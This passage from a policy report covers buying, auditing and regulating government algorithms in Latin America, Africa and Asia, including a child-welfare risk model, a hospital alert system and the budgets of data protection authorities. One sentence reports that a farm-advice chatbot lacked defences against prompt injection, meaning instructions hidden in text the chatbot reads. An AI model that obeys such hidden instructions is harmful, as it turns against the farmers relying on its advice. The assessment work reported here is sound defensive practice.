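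The ministry should then ask whether it needs an algorithm. An alert system that flags 2,000 families a month is of little use if social workers can visit only 400. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that many of the systems they assessed arrived "technology-first", before anyone planned for maintenance or for staff to act on the results. The ministry also has to check its data before it invites bids, because a supplier cannot predict much about refugees who are missing from the registry.

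A ministry can undermine the other conditions in its tender by giving too much weight to price. Chile's social security regulator, SUSESO, used the mandatory terms in 2023 to buy a model that helps process disputed medical leave claims. About 80 staff had handled some 200,000 claims in a year, and many claimants had low incomes. Rodrigo Moya, who managed the project, told Kaye that the terms gave too much weight to price and competition and too little to a supplier's experience with data protection and bias.

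A bidder that offers no bias testing can still win a tender that awards points for it. Suppose a tender gives 60 points for price, 30 for technical quality and 10 for bias testing, and two bidders are equal on quality. The first bids US$400,000 and offers no bias testing. The second bids US$520,000 and earns all 10 points for bias testing. If the lowest bid gets the full 60 points for price and others get proportionally fewer, the second bidder receives about 46 and loses by about four points overall. A ministry can avoid this by making bias testing a minimum requirement and comparing prices only among bidders that meet it.

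Moya still thought the mandatory terms had worked in part. They forced suppliers to analyse the effects of their models, helped him persuade SUSESO's finance staff that bias mattered, and pushed him to spend time on it despite his deadlines. This is one manager's account, but it suggests that a binding template can strengthen the position of officials who already want to do this work.

Before accepting the system, the ministry should test it on families whose data the supplier has never seen, and payment should depend on the result. If the ministry pays 20% on signature, 40% after a successful test and the rest during operation, a supplier that fails the test will have received only US$120,000 of the US$600,000. The ministry needs to set the pass mark before signing, because a supplier will resist a stricter one afterwards.

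A good test result can also encourage officials to rely too much on the system. Moya worried that colleagues would cite a low bias score as a reason to let the model decide claims alone, and the Chilean terms gave no guidance on how people and models should share decisions. The tender should therefore list the decisions an official must make, such as every refusal.

Once the system is running, the ministry should check its errors every year and after each major change. Suppliers often update software remotely, so results from testing version 3 may be a poor guide to version 4. A contract that lets the supplier change the model without notice is a clear warning sign.

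A ministry has to plan for the end of a contract before signing it, because leaving becomes harder every year. Suppose the supplier raises its yearly fee from US$90,000 to US$150,000, and moving to a competitor that charges the old fee would cost US$300,000. The ministry would need five years to recover that cost, and the supplier knows it. If the contract gives the ministry usable data and documentation, and this cuts the cost of moving to US$100,000, the ministry would recover it in 20 months.

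### Six clauses to insist on

The wording below is a starting point for a system that affects benefits, policing or child protection.

| Clause | Draft wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data and logs | The supplier shall give the ministry, and any auditor it appoints, the data, settings and decision logs within ten working days, including those that subcontractors hold. | The main contractor says that another company owns the software |
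| Error rates by group | The supplier shall help the ministry measure errors for each listed group before acceptance, every year and after any major change. The ministry may withhold payment while an error rate exceeds the agreed limit. | A good average hides a bad result for one group |
| Publication | The ministry may publish every audit, and shall do so within 60 days, leaving out only personal data and details that would endanger security. | Officials or funders bury an embarrassing report |
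| Human appeal | The system shall show an official the reasons for each result and let the official correct or overrule it on the same day. | An official accepts an objection but cannot change the outcome |
| Data return | When the contract ends, the supplier shall return all data in a common format and delete its copies. It shall not use the data for other products. | A company keeps the records of poor families |
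| Exit | The ministry shall own any scoring rules made for it, and may use the software for 12 months after the contract ends. The supplier shall hand over documentation that another firm can use. | Only the present supplier can realistically win the next tender |

Access to data and logs matters most because a ministry cannot verify the other promises without it. The clause names subcontractors so that a supplier cannot cite another company's licence to refuse access, as the one in Buenos Aires did. A supplier with a genuine trade secret can show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

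A small purchasing office can use the model clauses the EU published in 2025 instead of drafting everything itself. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version covers data quality, records, human oversight and accuracy, and a buyer can add an assessment of the effect on people's rights. A system that scores people for benefits needs these protections, unlike a chatbot that gives office opening hours.

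### Use in Chile, Brazil and Colombia

Chilean public bodies have had purchasing advice on AI audits for several years, but many still could not provide reports. When Consejo para la Transparencia asked for results, progress or audit reports on 14 systems, it received them for five. Public bodies said no such reports existed for seven and provided nothing on the other two. The science ministry had no documents on one system because the minister's office that developed it had left in March 2022.

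SUSESO's purchase under the mandatory terms cost 55.2 million pesos (about US$58,000). SUSESO told the Consejo para la Transparencia that the supplier's final report contained the results, but did not hand over the report. Even the best-documented Chilean purchase therefore had no effective guarantee of publication.

Of the five systems with outside contractors, three were contracted through direct awards, without a competitive tender. Two of those contracts went to parts of the University of Chile, which may have been the obvious choice. But without rival bids, a ministry has less leverage to demand an audit. Directive 44 rightly covers direct awards, but it would help more if it were binding.

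Brazil has mostly tested the purchasing process through pilots. The Brazilian branch of a World Economic Forum network adapted the Forum's AI procurement toolkit with São Paulo's metro and a large public hospital. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues report that the metro used Brazil's rules on buying innovation to obtain a model that predicts which sections of rail need maintenance. The metro also assessed the algorithm's impact and discussed the project with possible suppliers. The hospital had more than 60 separate systems and protocols, and ended up with a plan to organise its data before adopting more AI.

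These pilots suggest that a large public buyer can follow the steps, but neither involved refusing someone a benefit. Chile's contract language is better, and the metro is a useful example of how to assess a system during the purchase. Neither country has general, binding rules for buying AI.

Colombia now has the strongest duty of the three. Article 23 of its 2025 directive on algorithmic transparency requires public bodies to put transparency clauses in every contract for an algorithmic system. The deadline for applying the directive passed around the end of March 2026. A keyword search by the procurement agency found AI-related contracts worth 19.7 billion pesos (about US$5 million) in 2025. A small team could check these contracts for the required clauses.

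### The case for conditions on aid

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argued in July 2026 that funders could act faster than regulators. As far as they know, none of the dozen or so institutions that provide most of the US$350–600 million a year for AI in development makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They call for five commitments in grants, loans and public contracts:

- Require an independent evaluation, and pay for it from the project's budget.
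- Measure what happens to people, with local communities and experts involved.
- Add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on grantees and projects.
- Secure the right to publish before there are any findings.
- Pay for open tests and tools that work with any company's model.

If funders set aside 2% of their funding for evaluation, they would have US$7–12 million a year, enough for 140 to 240 evaluations at an assumed US$50,000 each. The two authors found fewer than 20 published evaluations in a decade.

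The best precedent for such conditions comes from medicine. In 2005, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before publishing them, and registrations in the main American database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after registration became mandatory. Other changes in research may explain part of that fall. The example still supports deciding on publication before the results are known, since people who dislike a result have a reason to withhold it. The audit report on the Latin American child-welfare system, for instance, is still unpublished.

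Newer philanthropic programmes have not changed this. Current AI began with US$400 million in 2025, and ten foundations in the Humanity AI coalition pledged US$500 million over five years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no evaluation condition in either, or in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's US$73.5 million programme. Vilas Dhar, that foundation's president, writes in his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that funders and advocates too often favour literacy campaigns and meetings, and are slower to pay for redress and independent oversight.

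### What lenders ask for now

The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, its main set of safeguards for investment projects, does not mention AI, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. But some of its general duties could apply to a system that scores people for benefits. Borrowers must assess whether a project's harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people, and must give those affected a way to complain. A Bank official could therefore ask, without waiting for a new policy, how often the system wrongly excludes eligible people in each group. If the social assessment for a loan-funded social registry does not mention wrongful exclusion, the official probably did not ask about it.

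Some other funders do more, though mostly at their own discretion. The Inter-American Development Bank adopted an ethics screening tool for AI projects, which Galdon Clavell's organisation had first used on the bank's behalf in 2020. The bank also paid for a published audit of a hospital system in Brazil. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported 13 assessments in Africa and Asia. Screening a proposal can stop a bad project early, but it cannot show how a system treats people after launch. The teams that GIZ supported were willing to share their code and data, but fixing the problems earned them no certificate or advantage in later tenders. A lender could give teams an incentive by releasing the next payment only after they fix the problems.

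### The Anthropic and Gates partnership

Private donors can also supply the technology itself. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a US$200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. It includes grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect it to pay for real services and public datasets for people the market neglects, and they consider open alternatives currently weaker.

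They also worry that many clinics, schools and farm services will come to depend on one commercial model, tested against benchmarks its own supplier developed. Nobody knows what these services will cost when the subsidy ends. Suppose a health chatbot answers a million questions a month at two US cents each. Credits would cover this at first, but a health ministry would later have to find US$240,000 a year or close the service.

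How serious the dependence becomes will vary with each project's terms. Replacing the language model behind a chatbot is usually easier than replacing a national benefits database, provided the ministry keeps its own records and test questions. The ministry would still need to test the new model in every language it uses. The two authors recommend independent evaluation and open tests that work with any model. A ministry could add a yearly trial with a competing model to learn what switching would involve before the credits run out.

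### Objections to conditions

Donor conditions can move control abroad. A finance ministry may answer to an office in Washington instead of its own parliament, and foreign consultants may decide what counts as fair. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept part of this concern and want evaluators based in the regions where the systems run. But donors already influence these systems, as when the World Bank promotes the registries that many countries use to rank poor families. A condition weakens local control less if the donor requires a published evaluation with error rates, while the country's state auditor chooses the evaluator and its parliament receives the report.

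Small suppliers may also struggle with the cost. A US$20,000 audit would have taken about a third of the contract price for SUSESO's contractor, but less than 1% for a company with a US$3 million contract. Large foreign firms could then win more tenders without offering safer systems. The ministry or funder should therefore pay for the audit and choose the auditor, which also makes the auditor less dependent on the supplier. Low-risk purchases can use lighter terms.

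Officials may lack the power to get these conditions. A small country that needs a system urgently and has only one bidder can hardly threaten to walk away. It has the most influence before it signs. Its influence also increases if several countries use the same clauses, because a supplier that refuses them then loses several customers. With a shared template, junior officials also don't have to defend each demand alone. If the supplier still refuses access to the logs, the ministry should keep the old method for decisions about benefits, unless that method is clearly worse.

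The case for compulsory evaluation also comes from people who could profit from it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published their paper through the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial counterpart sells AI audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors. They disclose both facts. Their claim that audits are cheap deserves particular caution because they attribute their own low costs to having done several hundred audits and assessments, and a new local firm would probably need more time and money. However, the Chilean figures, which come from a public body that does not sell audits, also show that many systems have no evaluation on record.

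## Testing a system for errors and bias

A contract can require a supplier to accept an evaluation, but the ministry still has to decide what kind to buy. To find out how often a system is wrong, evaluators have to compare its results with what happened to people, because written studies and interviews alone can't show this.

### Choosing between an impact assessment, a light assessment and an audit

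A ministry writes an impact assessment before launch, when it can still change or drop the system cheaply. The assessment is a forecast, so its quality depends on which questions the ministry thinks to ask. Racine notes in *Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that specialists do not fully agree on what an assessment should contain. A regulator that asks for one without specifying its contents may therefore receive only a short statement of good intentions. A template would prevent this by requiring the ministry to state which groups the system could harm, how often it expects the system to be wrong and who can switch it off.

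Racine wants assessments to repair past injustices as well as predict new ones. If an American company tested a mental health chatbot in rural India, for example, it would research the harm similar tools had done, pay local people for their advice and let communities control their data. Those steps are affordable and would probably make the assessment's predictions more accurate. She also suggests scholarships and investment in local computing, which may be worthwhile but would not help a regulator decide whether the chatbot is safe to launch.

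In a light assessment, an outsider reads the documents and questions the developers. *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that anyone may use and adapt. The assessor collects documents, holds a call of about 45 minutes to choose the main risks, then spends up to two hours discussing them with the team, local experts and, if possible, users. The result is a report of three to five pages. GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication & Replication Kit for AI Practitioners* (2026) estimates that the work takes 18 to 20 hours for a small project. Martín Zamorano and colleagues warn that the method doesn't replace an audit, which usually tests the system against a set standard.

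The costs of impact assessments and audits in the table are rough estimates.

| | Impact assessment | Light assessment | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best time | Before purchase or launch | While developers can still change the design | Before launch on past cases, then regularly in use |
| Main evidence | Plans, law, interviews with people affected | Documents and discussion with the developers | Records of scores, decisions and outcomes |
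| Cost | 2–4 weeks of an official's time | 18–20 hours | US$20,000–50,000 |
| Worth it for | Any system that affects benefits, policing or children | Crop advice, information services, early prototypes | Systems that can cost someone food, freedom or a child |

An audit costs little compared with a large benefits programme. Suppose a grant pays US$120 a year to 200,000 families, and the same number of families are entitled to it. An audit at US$50,000 would cost about 0.2% of the yearly budget. If its findings helped the ministry reduce the exclusion error by one percentage point, another 2,000 entitled families would receive a total of US$240,000 a year.

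A government may already employ people who can do part of this work. The Swiss Federal Audit Office has a modular guide to auditing AI that users can combine with ordinary methods such as project auditing. A state auditor elsewhere could do the same and hire a statistician for the measurements. In a 2022 survey cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, only 37% of self-described algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit, so the ministry should ask any outside bidder for a report from an audit it has completed.

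### The procedure

An auditor can use the same seven steps for a machine-learning model or a fixed formula:

1. Write down the harm that the system should prevent.
2. Find out exactly what the model predicts, and compare it with that harm.
3. Measure the detection rate and precision at the threshold staff actually use.
4. Repeat the measurements for each group that may be at a disadvantage.
5. Look for people who are missing from the data, and check whether the system scores them anyway.
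6. Follow a sample of scores to see what staff did with them.
7. Publish the results, with the number of cases behind every percentage.

The measurements need evidence from outside the system. To audit a food grant, interviewers have to visit a random sample of households, including some that the ministry refused and some that never applied. If the true exclusion error is around 35%, they need about 350 entitled households to estimate it to within five percentage points. If one household in five is entitled, that means about 1,750 visits. Estimating the error separately for refugees or Indigenous people, with the same margin, requires about 350 entitled households from that group.

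### A child-welfare model that predicts removal

Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the main findings of the unpublished child-welfare audit, which the firm Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020. The audited model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including school and criminal records. Every month it produces lists meant to help childhood offices in pilot municipalities find children whose rights are at risk. It suggests an alert for children with scores in the top 5%.

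The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, which is narrower than whether the child's rights are at risk. Its developers tested five possible proxies for that risk and chose this one because the model could predict it best. But many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without being removed. The programme may be full, a judge may decide against removal, or the agency may never hear of the case. The model therefore identifies children who resemble those the agency removed in the past, and it may miss children whom the agency has always overlooked.

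The auditors recommended telling every user about this difference. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't help the missed children. The agency could also ask teachers and nurses to refer children directly, and check how many of those children the model had scored as low risk.

### Why a score of 0.94 can mislead

The developers reported an "area under the ROC curve" of 0.94. This curve plots the detection rate against the share of unaffected children whom the model would wrongly flag at each possible threshold. The area is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. An area of 0.94 means that, given one random child whom the agency removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher score 94% of the time.

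Many of these comparisons are easy, because most children come from families with no sign of trouble. The area under the curve also covers thresholds that nobody uses. At the threshold actually used, the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated from their families and missed the other 27%. The "94% accurate" figure therefore doesn't justify a social worker ignoring a child the model hasn't flagged.

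Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not give the precision, but it can be estimated from their other figures. About 3 children in 1,000 enter the separation programme. The estimate in the table is based on the assumptions that the model flags exactly 5% of all children and that the detection rate from the test data holds for all of them.

| | Per 1,000 children | Among 3.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from their families | 3 | 11,700 |
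| Flagged | 50 | 195,000 |
| Flagged and removed | 2.2 | about 8,500 |
| Removed but not flagged | 0.8 | about 3,200 |
| Flagged but not removed | 47.8 | about 186,500 |

The estimated precision is 8,500 out of 195,000, or about 4%. The national totals are hypothetical because only the pilot municipalities receive alerts, but precision should be similar in those municipalities if they resemble the rest of the country.

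The precision is so low because removal is rare. If 300 children in 1,000 were removed instead of 3, and the model kept the same detection rate and wrongly flagged the same share of the others, its precision would be about 87%, but the area under the curve would still be 0.94. An auditor who reports only the area therefore leaves out the precision, which is what a social worker most needs to know.

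A model with 4% precision can still be useful. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely to be removed as the average child, which may justify a friendly visit or an offer of childcare. Some of the other 96% of flagged children may also need help, since removal is only a proxy for harm. But opening a removal case based on a flag alone would be indefensible.

### Indigenous, migrant and missing children

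The auditors compared groups with Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to receive a high-risk prediction. Many foreign children lacked a national identification number, so the records the model uses contained less about them. Their lower rate of high-risk predictions therefore probably doesn't mean that they were safer.

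Indigenous children, by contrast, had a predicted risk about 1.3 times that of other children, although the developers had deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model. Other variables can contain much of the same information. The auditors found that scores were higher for children whose parents had less education and who lived in poorer municipalities, and they concluded that the system in practice detected poverty.

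These ratios measure how often the model flags each group, not how often it is wrong about them. The model may flag Indigenous children more often because they face more danger, in which case the higher rate could be appropriate, or because it learned from the decisions of an agency that removed them too readily. The auditors would need an independent review of individual cases to distinguish between these explanations, because the removal records may contain the same prejudice.

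Leaving out a protected attribute can make discrimination harder to measure without preventing it. The auditors recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, but a hostile official could use such a list against the people on it. To reduce that risk, a statistics office could hold the information separately and give the ministry only totals, or interviewers could ask a sample of families who agree to take part.

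Other results seem to reflect what the agency chose to record. The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. When a record contained information about the mother, the child was about twice as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. A child with a relative who had been through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to receive one. This link may reflect a real danger in some families, but it also means that one unnecessary intervention can make a child's brothers and sisters more likely to be rated high-risk.

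The developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17, and those without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. No one could know how accurate those scores were, and children without parental information may be among those most in need of help. Until someone tests the model on these children, the agency should mark them "not scored" and have a person review their cases. A busy official may read a blank or zero score as low risk.

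### Robot Laura and the trouble with small groups

Robot Laura is software that alerts Brazilian hospital staff to patients who may be getting worse. It uses age, sex, length of stay and vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen levels. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. *Robô Laura* (2021), an audit by Eticas for the Inter-American Development Bank, tested the software on 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil.

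The model predicts death in hospital, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. At this hospital, the software flagged 31.2% of the men and 26.2% of the women, while 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women died. The threshold is deliberately set to flag more patients than die, because failing to flag a patient who dies is worse than checking a patient unnecessarily. The table, like the audit, excludes seven patients under 18.

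| Patients | Alerts followed by death | Precision | Deaths without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 19 of 28 | 67.9% | 1 of 20 |
| Women 18–39 | 11 of 28 | 39.3% | 1 of 12 |
| Men 40–59 | 58 of 102 | 56.9% | 2 of 60 |
| Women 40–59 | 48 of 114 | 42.1% | 4 of 52 |
| Men 60 and over | 146 of 290 | 50.3% | 9 of 155 |
| Women 60 and over | 116 of 256 | 45.3% | 6 of 122 |

The auditors concluded that the software underestimated the risk to women aged 18 to 39, and recommended warning staff. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The software's low precision for these women means more false alarms, which suggests that it overestimated their risk. It predicted 28 deaths among the women and 12 occurred, while among the men it predicted 28 and 20 occurred. Only the deaths it failed to predict support the auditors' conclusion, and there was one in each group. If the woman whose death was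 missed had received an alert, the miss rate for women would have fallen from 8.3% to zero.

Most of the gap in precision comes from the different death rates, 14% for the young men and 5.5% for the young women. The software wrongly flagged similar shares of the patients who survived, 7% of these men and 8% of these women. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect predictor cannot have the same precision, miss rate and false alarm rate for both. A ministry therefore has to say in advance which error matters most. For a hospital alert, that is probably missed deaths, and the auditors needed several hundred deaths among young women to measure that error but had only 12.

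Some alerts counted as false may have saved lives. If a nurse responded in time and the patient survived, the records contain an alert but no death. An auditor can only tell these alerts from false ones by checking what staff did.

There is little evidence on whether the software improves care. The audit cites an earlier study of 60 patients with infections at a private hospital in Curitiba. After the software was introduced, the average time before staff attended to a patient fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time before patients received antibiotics did not change significantly. Laura's own team told the auditors that doctors seldom used the screen regularly, so even accurate alerts could go unseen.

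The audit compared patients only by sex and age, so it cannot show whether the software works equally well for Black or poor patients. Its publication is still valuable because the auditors printed the counts as well as the percentages, which lets others check and dispute their conclusions.

### Salta's teenage pregnancy predictor

In 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, governor of the Argentine province of Salta, said technology could identify five or six years ahead which girls were 86% "predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires had no access to the system, so they checked the claim by studying the method its developers had published. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists their note as a report on the case.

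They found that training records had contaminated the test data. The developers had copied some records to balance the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so nearly identical records ended up in both. If 40% of the test records have a copy in the training set, and the model gets all of those right but only 70% of the new cases, it will appear to be 82% accurate. An auditor can prevent this by assigning each person to the training or test set before any records are copied, then keeping every copy of that person's record in the same set.

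The researchers also doubted that anyone could answer the governor's question with the data, because the survey recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant, not what happened to her five or six years later. Some families may also have hidden a pregnancy from the interviewer. In 2023, Revista CTS published an article on bias in the Salta case by Karina Pedace, Tobías Schleider and Tomás Balmaceda.

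The review cost little because the method was public. It did not measure the true error rate, which would have required following girls for several years. Better data would not have settled the main objection that a province should not keep a list of named girls and their predicted pregnancies. The province could instead offer health care and sex education to all girls.

### Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia

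Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe thirteen light assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ between 2022 and 2026. The projects included coffee-yield forecasts in Uganda, landslide warnings in Rwanda, crop mapping in Telangana and a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya. Most were at an early stage, so the teams could make changes cheaply. For the Ugandan forecasts, the assessors recommended including more women in the dataset and removing farmers' identities before the data was published.

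The open guide shows how an assessor can find such problems without running the model. For the coffee forecasts, the assessors wrote down possible biases before the discussion. For example, if farmers had to upload photographs, those without smartphones would be missing from the data. The assessors also asked whether lenders might use the forecasts, and whether cooperatives would then get loans more easily than small farmers.

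An assessment of a farm-advice chatbot in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar found careful checks on the quality of its answers. But the developers had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the chatbot reads, and no plan for handling incidents. It was also unclear who would correct bad advice, because several organisations supplied the data, models and services.

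GIZ says that teams have applied the guide in more than 16 contexts, up from seven projects in 2023. This is good evidence that small teams can use it, but not that it reduces harm, because nobody has published a comparison with similar unassessed projects. None of the thirteen systems decides who receives benefits or whom the police arrest. For systems that do, 20 hours of document review and discussion might reveal a bad proxy, but an assessor would still need outcome data to measure the exclusion error.

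### How many audits there have been

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments, but they do not say which databases or languages they searched, so other researchers cannot repeat the count. The number also depends heavily on what qualifies as an audit or assessment. The table uses only the examples in their paper.

| What to count | Total |
|---|---|
| Audits in the strict sense | 8 |
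| Strict audits that someone published | 6 |
| Published audits, plus five other bodies of work counted once each | 11 |
| Published audits, plus every assessment in those bodies of work | More than 30 |

The largest total includes the thirteen assessments with GIZ and more than a dozen that Chile's GobLab published as short summaries. This total is generous, because GIZ and Eticas published their method but not necessarily each result. But the definition used excludes journalism, so it would leave out the reconstruction of Kenya's health premiums, which measured exclusion errors more directly than several of the audits did.

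Three of the six published audits tested commercial face or speech recognition services in India instead of a particular public system. The other three concerned Robot Laura, Salta and the face recognition network in Buenos Aires. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. The exact number is uncertain, but even 35 evaluations would be few compared with the 721 AI systems that researchers in Bogotá found operating in Latin America and the Caribbean alone.

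*Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), a newer audit from outside the Global South, examines fairness at Barcelona's public employment agency, which cooperated throughout. Eticas audited a similar job-matching system in Latin America in 2020 and 2021, with records on more than 25,000 job seekers, but the report remains unpublished. Public employment agencies can evidently undergo an outside audit without serious harm, so a ministry that refuses to release one should have to explain why.

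### How audits fail

Eticas delivered the child-welfare audit in March 2020. Because the report remains unpublished, Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone followed its recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children. Even the open guide leaves publication to a discussion with the project team. Martín Zamorano and colleagues explain that developers may speak less freely if everything they say will become public. An assessor could keep the interviews confidential and still publish the error rates, the missing groups and the recommendations.

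Other audits fail because the auditor cannot get access to the system, as Amnesty International found with Telangana's Samagra Vedika. Experts disagree about how much access is necessary. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that an auditor mostly needs to know what happened to people and rarely needs to see inside the model. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that sending a system questions and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also see the model's internal workings, its training data and the developers' documents.

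An auditor can usually show that a benefits formula excludes entitled families by examining its outcomes. To explain why, or to predict what the next version will do, the auditor needs the weights and the data. If a ministry withholds both, an outsider can still survey rejected applicants through community groups. People who come forward may have had worse experiences than others, so the survey can prove that particular errors occur but cannot reliably estimate how often.

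*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of software that screens job applications, criticises audits that measure fairness but assume the tool works. A lottery that left out 80% of entitled families would pass many fairness tests, because it would exclude every group at about the same rate. The study also warns that a fairness result is only as reliable as the labels, the records that an auditor treats as the correct answers.

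An audit can also protect the organisation that ordered it. A ministry might commission a check of only its benefits system's cybersecurity, then announce that the system has "passed an independent audit". In a 2024 review of AI audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultants and others, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. This is a reason not to treat an audit as proof of safety, but errors are still worth measuring even if some organisations ignore the results.

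A journalist or member of parliament can often recognise when an audit is being used as cover, even without technical training. The report may give overall accuracy but no exclusion error, or percentages without the number of people they are based on. It may omit the software version, or leave out refugees and people without papers. If the auditors found serious errors, the ministry should be able to name the official who has to correct them and the date of the next test.

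## Enforcing the rules and handling complaints with few staff

A ministry can ignore even a damning audit unless someone has the power to make it act. Adams and colleagues examined how the 104 countries with at least one AI framework had implemented it. Seventy had run training courses or workshops, 28 had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring results. Workshops are inexpensive and uncontroversial, while an oversight body needs salaries every year and will eventually embarrass a minister. Even Brazil's AI plan allocates less than 0.5% of its budget to oversight.

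### What data protection authorities can afford

In most developing countries, the data protection authority is the closest thing to an AI regulator. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026) counted 44 African countries with a data protection law in April, but only 37 with a working authority. Lesotho passed its law in 2011 and had not appointed its commission more than a decade later, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*.

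Kenya's data protection authority had 860.3 million shillings (about US$6.6 million) in the year to June 2025, according to the annual report printed in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. That year it registered 6,965 organisations, received 2,071 complaints, carried out 46 audits and inspections, and reviewed 76 impact assessments. It counts 1,988 complaints as resolved but made only 101 formal determinations, so the number resolved is a poor guide to how many people got what they asked for. The annual report's text lists 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices for the year, but a table lists 16 and 20. A small office needs a single list of its orders, with a date for checking each one, or it won't know which ones organisations have ignored.

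Kenya's data protection authority can order compensation for individuals, which the High Court did not do in its Worldcoin ruling. The authority had issued 184 such orders by January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). But its money comes from the treasury through the government's information technology department, and often arrives late. Its plan for 2025–2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*, or about 2.5 billion a year. That is nearly three times its 2024/25 budget.

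South Africa's Information Regulator had 110.8 million rand (about US$6.2 million) in 2024/25, about three quarters of it for staff. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) describes how private companies hire away privacy specialists it has trained. The regulator had about 100 employees in early 2025 and planned to recruit 40 more, according to the law firm Michalsons. *Firms under-report POPIA breaches as cyber attacks rise* (Mawson, 2025) reports that it resolved 637 of 1,044 complaints and assessed 13 organisations in 2023/24. For 2026/27 it aims to finalise 40% of its enforcement committee's findings on time, down from the 100% it achieved in 2024/25.

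Authorities elsewhere also vary greatly in size and stability. India's new Data Protection Board has four seats for a country of more than 1.4 billion people. In September 2025, Brazil's president turned the country's authority into a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts. Mexico's government abolished its authority in March 2025 and gave the work to a ministry, although the authority had constitutional protection and a budget of over 1 billion pesos (more than US$50 million).

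### Whom they have fined or stopped

Even small authorities have acted against companies. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports that Angola's authority fined a technology company US$505,000. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports that the broadcaster MultiChoice was fined US$500,000 in Nigeria. It also reports Uganda's first criminal conviction under its data law, which sent a director of a digital lender to prison in July 2025. Brazil's authority barred Worldcoin's operator from paying people for iris scans in January 2025, and the Philippine authority ordered the operator to stop processing personal data in autumn 2025.

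Acting against ministries has been harder. South Africa's regulator fined the justice and education departments 5 million rand (about US$280,000) each. BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* reports that both fines remain in dispute. The regulator has to pay lawyers while the disputes continue. An order to correct a decision by a fixed date is usually more useful against a public body than a fine. None of these cases tested whether a formula had wrongly refused people a benefit.

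### Five possible homes for enforcement

A government can create an AI commissioner, as Kenya's stalled bill proposed, or give the work to an existing body. The costs and times below are rough estimates for a small country, based on US$30,000 a year per official and two to four new specialists in an existing body.

| Body | Independence | Extra cost a year | Time to a first result | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
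| New AI commissioner | Depends on who can dismiss the commissioner | US$900,000 | 2–4 years | No well-known enforcement case in the Global South |
| Data protection authority | Often good in law, weaker over money | US$120,000 | 3–12 months | Brazil's stopped payments for iris scans |
| Sector regulator | Good over companies, poor over its own ministry | US$60,000 | Days to months | Malaysia's blocked Grok |
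| Ombudsman | Usually good, but many can only recommend | US$60,000 | 2–6 months | Kenya's got the health authority to name its 43 variables |
| State auditor | Usually the best protected | US$60,000 | 6–18 months | Kenya's examined the health scheme's computer system |

The state auditor is the most neglected of these. Auditors can normally demand records from any ministry and report directly to parliament, so they don't need a new law to ask how often a benefits formula is wrong. Kenya's Auditor-General reported in March 2025 that the government did not own the health scheme's information system, which cost 104.8 billion shillings (about US$800 million), and had procured it without competitive bidding. But auditors usually investigate after the money has been spent, and they cannot order the health authority to lower Peris Nduta's premium.

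Cenfri recommends involving sector regulators because many data protection authorities are overburdened. This makes sense for loan apps, since the central bank already has inspectors and can withdraw a licence, but much less sense for benefits, where the obvious sector regulator is the ministry that runs the formula. *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face* (Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson, 2022) points out that many data protection authorities have a similar problem, because they must police the government while sitting inside ministries or depending on them for money.

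Most small countries would probably do best to put four specialists in the data protection authority and have the state auditor measure error rates once a year. If the authority depends on the ministry it would have to investigate, the ombudsman is a safer choice, provided parliament lets it issue binding orders. A lawsuit accused Nigeria's government of failing to fund its data protection authority, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament can reduce the risk of underfunding by voting the enforcement budget separately, for several years at a time.

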